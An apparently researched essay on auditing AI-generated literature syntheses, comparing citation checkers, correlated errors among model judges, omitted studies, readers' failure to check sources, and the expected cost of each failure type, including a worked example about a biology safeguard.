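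Models do less well at comparing a claim with a published source. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 citations from a report with many deliberate errors. The cited source supported the claim in 18.4% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for identifying these supported claims, at 0.750, but the difference between the models could have been due to chance. If its precision and recall were equal, a quarter of the citations it accepted did not support their claims. That share should be lower in an ordinary report, where more of the citations support their claims.

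In law, the checker in *GANDR* (2026) caught 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and about 80% of its flags were right. However, the annotators saw only the claims the tool had extracted from each answer, so the test couldn't count claims the tool had missed. Clear writing also makes claims easier to check. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a model and researchers agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Agreement rose to 81% after the team removed one system's claims, which the researchers often found confusing.

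### Checking a review against PRISMA

A model can also check whether a review reports the items on the PRISMA checklist. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-Max on 120 reviews in rehabilitation medicine and compared its answers with human ones. Its sensitivity was 95.1% and its specificity was 49.3%.

A "positive" here is an item that the review reported, so the model recognised 95.1% of the reported items but also wrongly marked about half of the missing ones as reported. A typical review in the team's collection reported 33 of 53 items, leaving out 20. At these rates, the model would find about 10 of the 20 omissions and wrongly flag two reported items. An auditor who read only the flagged items would miss the other 10 omissions.

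The model's results for items that an auditor often needs varied widely:

| Item | Reviews that lacked it | Times the model passed it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Information sources | 52 | 49 |
| Search strategy | 58 | 19 |
| Selection process | 15 | 14 |
| Excluded studies | 101 | 23 |
| Outcomes sought | 68 | 68 |
| How certainty was assessed | 76 | 3 |

Kataoka and colleagues suggest using models with high sensitivity for a first pass, to miss fewer items. Those models would be the wrong choice for finding omissions, because they tend to mark more missing items as present. In a smaller test on ten emergency medicine reviews, GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7%. In the typical review, it would find about 17 of the 20 omissions and raise eight false alarms, which a person could check quickly. It cost about 18 cents a review. These are 2025 models, and current ones may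 do better, but an auditor should still find out how often a checker marks missing items as present.

### Links that a system adds afterwards

A link between a claim and a passage doesn't prove that the claim came from the passage, because an agent can write a sentence from memory and then attach a suitable reference. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the passage was the source of the statement.

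Some audit tools add all their links after recording an agent's work. LEDGER saves an agent's session unchanged, then uses a model to group the entries and infer which of them support each claim. Kim and colleagues demonstrated it on an analysis of air pollution data and a programming task. They warn that the inferred links may be incomplete or wrong, so they keep the original entries visible and treat the graph of links only as an aid.

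If the linked passage supports the claim, a link added after the claim was written is as useful for checking it as one added earlier. But a late link, like the White House's replacement references for the MAHA report, doesn't show that anyone considered the evidence before reaching the conclusion.

To show that the link between a claim and its evidence is original, the system has to save the link as it writes the claim. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that people could alter their logs afterwards, and the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history. Depositing a hash of the log with an outside archive helps, because someone who alters a log can calculate a new hash and replace one stored in the same package.

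Some details can't be added later if nobody recorded them at the time. Babaiha and colleagues, who argue for auditable evidence records, disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to help find and summarise literature but didn't systematically record the model versions.

### Reviewing models that share the writer's errors

If one model writes a claim and another approves it, both may have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Two of the best models from one company may therefore give less protection than they appear to.

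Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches a standard formula for *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

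With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, so adding more models soon stops helping.

A reviewer from another company isn't always more thorough. In Zhou and Yu's project, outside models approved some code after trying a small set of inputs. An internal review then tried many more inputs and reported defects, and every defect the team re-tested was real.

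An auditor can test a reviewing model by planting errors and counting how many it finds. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that reviewing models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its logical opposite. If a model accepts both "the trial found more heart attacks" and "the trial did not find more heart attacks", it must be wrong about one of them. This won't catch a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite, so a person should still check the decisive claims.

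### Copyrighted sources

A complete trail would include the text of every source, but publishing that text would often infringe copyright. In Kataoka and colleagues' PRISMA test, only 108 of the 257 reviews in the two source collections had a licence that allowed the team to release them.

For restricted sources, Zhou and Yu publish the web address, retrieval date, hash and extracted data, along with short quotations where allowed. Binkyte and colleagues suggest giving most readers a summary and hashes, and letting a trusted auditor see redacted logs. Either approach lets someone with a journal subscription repeat much of the check, although other readers would have to trust that person.

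Hashes of whole articles may cause false alarms, because some publishers stamp each PDF with details of the download, so copies of the same article can have different hashes. A page number and a short quotation are less precise but more useful, since an auditor can find the passage in any copy.

### Studies that nobody found

Like a citation check, the AAR measures can't reveal missing studies, because they cover only the claims in the report and the sources the agent retrieved. If an agent found 5 of 50 relevant trials and described them accurately, it could score 1.0 for coverage and soundness. Missing a trial with the opposite result could even improve its contradiction transparency score, because there would be one fewer conflict to disclose.

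Adding the searches and rejected studies to the trail would help. An auditor can also test whether a search finds papers she already knows are relevant. Babaiha and colleagues tested their PubMed search this way, using papers they had already cited. The test is useful, but well-known papers are usually the easiest to find, so a search could pass and still miss an obscure report of a rare harm.

Careful records don't prevent this kind of omission. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) proposes publication records that outsiders can test, and includes a comparison with related proposals that was frozen on a fixed date. A later audit found that the comparison omitted four relevant preprints available before that date, including the paper that proposed the AAR standard.

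## Which failures change a risk decision

An auditor with one day for a long synthesis can't check everything, so she has to decide which failures to look for first. A failure matters more if it is common, if it usually escapes checking, if it would change the decision, and if the wrong decision is costly. Multiplying these four factors gives a rough expected loss:

expected loss = *p* × *e* × *c* × *L*

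Here *p* is the chance that a synthesis contains the failure, *e* is the chance that nobody catches it before the decision, *c* is the chance that an uncaught failure changes the decision, and *L* is the loss from a wrong decision. Multiplying *p*, *e* and *c* gives the chance that the failure leads to a wrong decision.

### An example with invented numbers

All the inputs in this table are invented. The first two rows describe a case in which people check references but rarely notice omissions. In the last two rows, nobody checks references, the decision depends on one false reference, and omitted papers rarely matter.

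| | *p* | *e* | *c* | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Omissions | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Fabricated references, unchecked and decisive | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Omissions that seldom matter | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |

In the first case, omissions are 180 times as likely as fabricated references to cause a wrong decision. In the second, fabricated references are about twice as likely as omissions to cause one.

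Omissions rank above fabricated references unless several inputs change. If nobody checks but the other inputs stay the same, the figure for fabricated references rises only to 0.005. If the whole decision also rests on the false reference, the figure rises to 0.05, still below the 0.09 for omissions. Omissions would then rank lower only if they changed the choice less than about 11% of the time, so it is worth finding out how often missing or flawed evidence changes a conclusion.

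### How often flawed evidence changes a conclusion

The largest body of evidence comes from retracted trials. When a journal retracts a trial, researchers can remove it from every meta-analysis that included it and check whether the result changes. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 3,902 meta-analyses.

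| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Not all of these changes would affect treatment, so estimates of *c* based on these figures range from about 0.04 to 0.2, depending on which changes are counted.

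Conclusions changed direction more often in meta-analyses of harms (11.6%) than in those of benefits (8.0%), probably because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them. The odds of a change in direction were also 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with 10 studies as in those with 20 or more.

In one review, all eight trials comparing dizziness after placebo and after droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, were later retracted. The pooled risk ratio had been 1.01, meaning almost no difference in risk, but without those trials the review had no evidence for the comparison. A 2014 guideline that used the review calls the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established", though that claim may have rested on plenty of other evidence. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on seriously distorted reviews, but they didn't test how many recommendations would change.

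A smaller study suggests a similar range. CRESS, a French research centre, reports that its team and a collaborator recalculated 166 meta-analyses from reviews in leading medical journals. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, statistical significance changed in 18 of them, or about 11%.

Both studies may understate the problem. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the larger study, points out that retractions can take years and cover only a small part of the flawed evidence, so some of the "corrected" results probably still include bad trials.

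A retracted trial adds numbers to the pool, as does a study that a tool wrongly includes. For example, in a meta-analysis about which messages persuaded people, *AutoSynthesis* included a study of which messages they preferred. By contrast, a fabricated reference in prose usually adds no data.

*Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) describes a more direct test of omissions, in which researchers removed publications at random from 32 reviews and recalculated the results. Removing one publication per review changed 38 of 824 outcomes (4.6%), and removing five changed about 24%. In many cases, too little data remained to calculate an estimate.

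*Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* tested nine quick reviews against full Cochrane reviews of the same three topics. Seven would have led to the same conclusion, and two no longer had enough information to reach one. The failure rate was therefore 22%, close to the invented 0.20, but nine reviews are too few to establish the rate. The two failures were also relatively safe, provided the reader learns that there was too little evidence and doesn't take "no evidence of harm" to mean "no harm".

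Real searches don't miss studies at random, and the missing ones can be unusually important. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the first pass through 1,743 records used a fixed set of rules and missed at least three eligible studies, two of which are now among the more consequential in the review. *Efficiency and Workload Reduction of Semi-automated Citation Screening Software* reports that a screening tool missed some pivotal articles for a clinical guideline, including one from 1995 that may have used different terms.

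### Results that nobody published

If researchers withhold results because of what they show, the published evidence is biased even if a tool finds all of it. *ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, gives the example of a trial in which an injection improves shoulder strength but not pain. The investigators might never publish the trial, or might write only that pain was "not different between groups", which gives a reviewer no numbers to pool.

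ROB-ME is a method for judging this bias. Reviewers make a table of studies and outcomes, mark each missing result and consider why it is missing. They then ask whether including the missing results would notably change the pooled estimate, which is close to asking about *c*. An auditor could use the same table for studies that an AI tool missed.

The two problems can reinforce each other. *Risk of Bias in Network Meta-Analysis (RoB NMA) tool* notes that researchers cite statistically significant results more often, which makes those results easier to find. A search tool that favours well-known papers would therefore tend to miss the same kind of result that investigators fail to publish.

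Data on harms are especially likely to be missing. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) compared journal articles with unpublished documents about the same trials. Someone who read only the articles would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis that found 79% of 322 systematic reviews lacked full data on the main harm.

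But Golder and colleagues also compared 20 meta-analyses of harms with and without the unpublished data. Adding the data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of them but seldom changed the direction or significance of the result. An omission can therefore be very common and still have a low *c*, as in the second invented case. The exception is a harm that appears only in unpublished documents, which a reader of the journals wouldn't know to ask about.

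### Whether readers check

Most people don't open the sources of an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is based on the browsing data of 900 US adults. They followed a source in Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. In a UK survey described in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. This is compatible with the 1% figure, since a person who sometimes clicks may still ignore most links.

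People rarely check references in everyday searches, where little is usually at stake, but they also rarely check them when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students that task with nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every system, and were still mostly very satisfied with the answers.

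Visible citations also make people trust an answer more, whether or not it is more accurate. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put questions to a chatbot. The team added citations only after the chatbot had written its answer, so the citations couldn't have made the answer more accurate. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the links came from other people's questions. They checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and those who checked more tended to trust the answers less.

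In a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that reference links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were valid. People in the smaller experiment trusted random citations less than relevant ones, perhaps because a web address about an unrelated subject looks odd. An AI tool's unsupported citations usually lead to a page on the right subject, so they would be harder to spot.

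Some people do check but rely on the wrong aid. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from three articles, with about 30% of the facts deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation of the answer by the same model that had produced it. The last column can be calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates.

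| Aid | Seconds per fact | Facts accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong facts caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% |

People with the explanation were fastest and caught the fewest errors, yet they were as confident as the others. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the missed errors, because most of the facts were correct, so people who accept nearly everything are usually right.

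The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions, because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. A model with neutral instructions might do less harm. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Still, an auditor should prefer a tool that shows her the source passage over one that just marks the claim as correct.

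Researchers who want to check a language model's answers can find it difficult. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use language models for research tasks. The academics found it harder to get what they needed when sources were unclear or when answers didn't match their sources.

### When several reports share an error

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If two checks each miss 30% of errors independently, both miss 9% of errors. If the second check uses the same model and search index and misses the same errors, both miss 30%. The decision maker may still feel more confident because the two reports agree.

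Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, which is called correlated error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer was available but lost the vote on about 14% of them.

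Model judges on a panel also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. In these tests, the models chose from a fixed set of answers, so two models could make the same mistake more easily than in a free-form report.

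Forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three leading companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. At 0.77, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. But when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of that correlation comes from the events. The human figures also came from different questions.

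Using models from different companies is a weak safeguard. *Patient-Specific Implant Design* used AI systems from more than one vendor for screening and appraisal, and warns that agreement between them isn't verification.

A shared search index can cause the same problem even if the models differ completely. Three teams that search the same database will all miss a study that isn't in it. Human reviewers share errors too. Each retracted trial that reached a meta-analysis appeared in about three reviews on average, and those reviews could have seemed to confirm one another. When two reports agree, an auditor should compare their lists of studies and ask which models and databases each team used. If the lists are nearly the same, the reports are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

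### The five failures ranked

This is a rough ranking of failures in a synthesis written by a tool that can search, from most to least likely to cause a wrong decision. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured all the factors for the same set of decisions.

| Failure | How common | Escapes checking | Changes the choice | Usual effect on a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Very common | Nearly always | Sometimes, more often for rare harms | Understates it |
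| Unsupported citation | Common | Often | Often, if the claim is decisive | Either |
| False consensus | Probably common | Usually | If experts disagree about a decisive claim | Understates it if most papers report no danger |
| Unsupported clustering | Unknown | Usually | Mainly in decisions about priorities | Usually understates it |
| Fabricated reference | Uncommon | Seldom, if anyone looks | Seldom | Either |

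A synthesis that omits a relevant document usually understates the hazard, because the missing document may be the only one that reports a rare harm. But in a field where alarming results attract most of the attention, studies that found no danger may go unpublished or uncited, and a synthesis without them can overstate the hazard.

Fabricated references and unsupported citations make whatever the text already claims look better supported. For example, false references backed warnings about children's health in one of the two US health documents and the promised benefits of a teaching programme in the other.

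A synthesis that reports a false consensus hides disagreement among its sources. Columbia Journalism Review quotes researchers who say that a model gives all its sources equal weight, regardless of their expertise. Twenty papers that repeat an old safety claim could then outweigh the one paper that measured a harm. Clustering studies by theme usually understates a hazard because it spreads the studies of that hazard across several themes.

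The ranking also affects how to sample. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a model wrote from memory, but only 25% of the data that a tool extracted from indexed papers. This makes sense if only the error rate matters, but the auditor should check every decisive claim, whichever tool produced it.

### A safeguard against a dangerous capability

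Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to block some biology answers because its model might help novices make a dangerous toxin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the evidence and compares the result with those criteria. If the developer has done this, an auditor can see how large an error would have to be to change the decision.

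If the safeguard would prevent all of the harm, it is worth having when *q* × *H* > *S*, where *q* is the probability that the model really gives novices this help, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *S* is the cost of the safeguard. With invented values of 50 for *H* and 1 for *S*, the developer should adopt the safeguard if *q* is above 2%.

Suppose the synthesis **omits a study** whose result is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The synthesis puts *q* at 1%, so the developer does nothing. Including the study would multiply the odds by five and raise *q* to 4.8%. The expected harm would then be 2.4, so leaving out a safeguard that costs 1 produces a net expected loss of 1.4.

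A fabricated reference to an equally strong study raises the synthesis's estimate of *q* from 0.8% to 4%. Without that reference, the expected harm is 0.4, so the developer has an expected loss of 0.6 from paying 1 for the safeguard.

The omission causes more than twice as much loss as the other error, even though both involve a study of the same strength. When a safeguard is cheap and the potential harm is severe, understating the danger is generally worse than overstating it.

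The result depends on the safeguard. If the developer were considering withholding the model altogether, at a cost of 20, the threshold would be 40%. Neither error would then change the choice, so an auditor could reasonably spend her time on other checks.

The other failures could affect the same decision. A tool might cite a test of trained chemists as evidence about novices, or report a consensus that models give no real help even though most of the papers repeat one test of an old model. Ziosi and colleagues write that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes fast, so an auditor should be suspicious of any synthesis that reports one. She should also ask how the developer, a government institute and an outside evaluator each reached their view, because their agreement is little evidence about the danger if all three asked the same research agent.

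### The case for starting with fabricated references

Some people would rank fabricated references first, regardless of the harm the references themselves do, because they show that nobody read the sources. Nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so a reader who finds one cited has good reason to doubt the rest of the synthesis.

A fabricated reference can be strong evidence that nobody read the sources. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20% of syntheses are written without anyone reading the sources, and that fabricated references appear in 30% of those syntheses but only 1% of the others. If an auditor finds a fabricated reference, the chance that nobody read the sources rises from 20% to 88%. She should then expect unsupported citations and omissions too, and could reasonably reject the document without looking for them.

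Finding no fabricated references is much weaker evidence, and lowers her estimate of the chance that nobody read the sources only from 20% to 15%. Search tools weaken the test further. If they reduce the share of syntheses with fabricated references from 30% to 3% among those whose sources nobody read, a clean result leaves her estimate at almost 20%.

Retracted trials provide a similar test for human reviews, since a reviewer can look up a trial's status in a public database. Xu and colleagues found 847 reviews with retracted trials in their meta-analyses. Of these, 324 (38%) were published after at least one of those trials had been retracted. Some may already have been with a publisher by then, but the team concludes that reviewers don't routinely check for retractions. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were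 corrected after a retraction.

Both views can be right, because the most harmful failure needn't be the best one to look for first. Software can check in minutes whether every reference exists and whether any trial has been retracted. If a person confirms a problem it finds, the auditor can send the synthesis back. Otherwise, she should spend nearly all her remaining time checking the decisive claims and searching for studies the synthesis left out.
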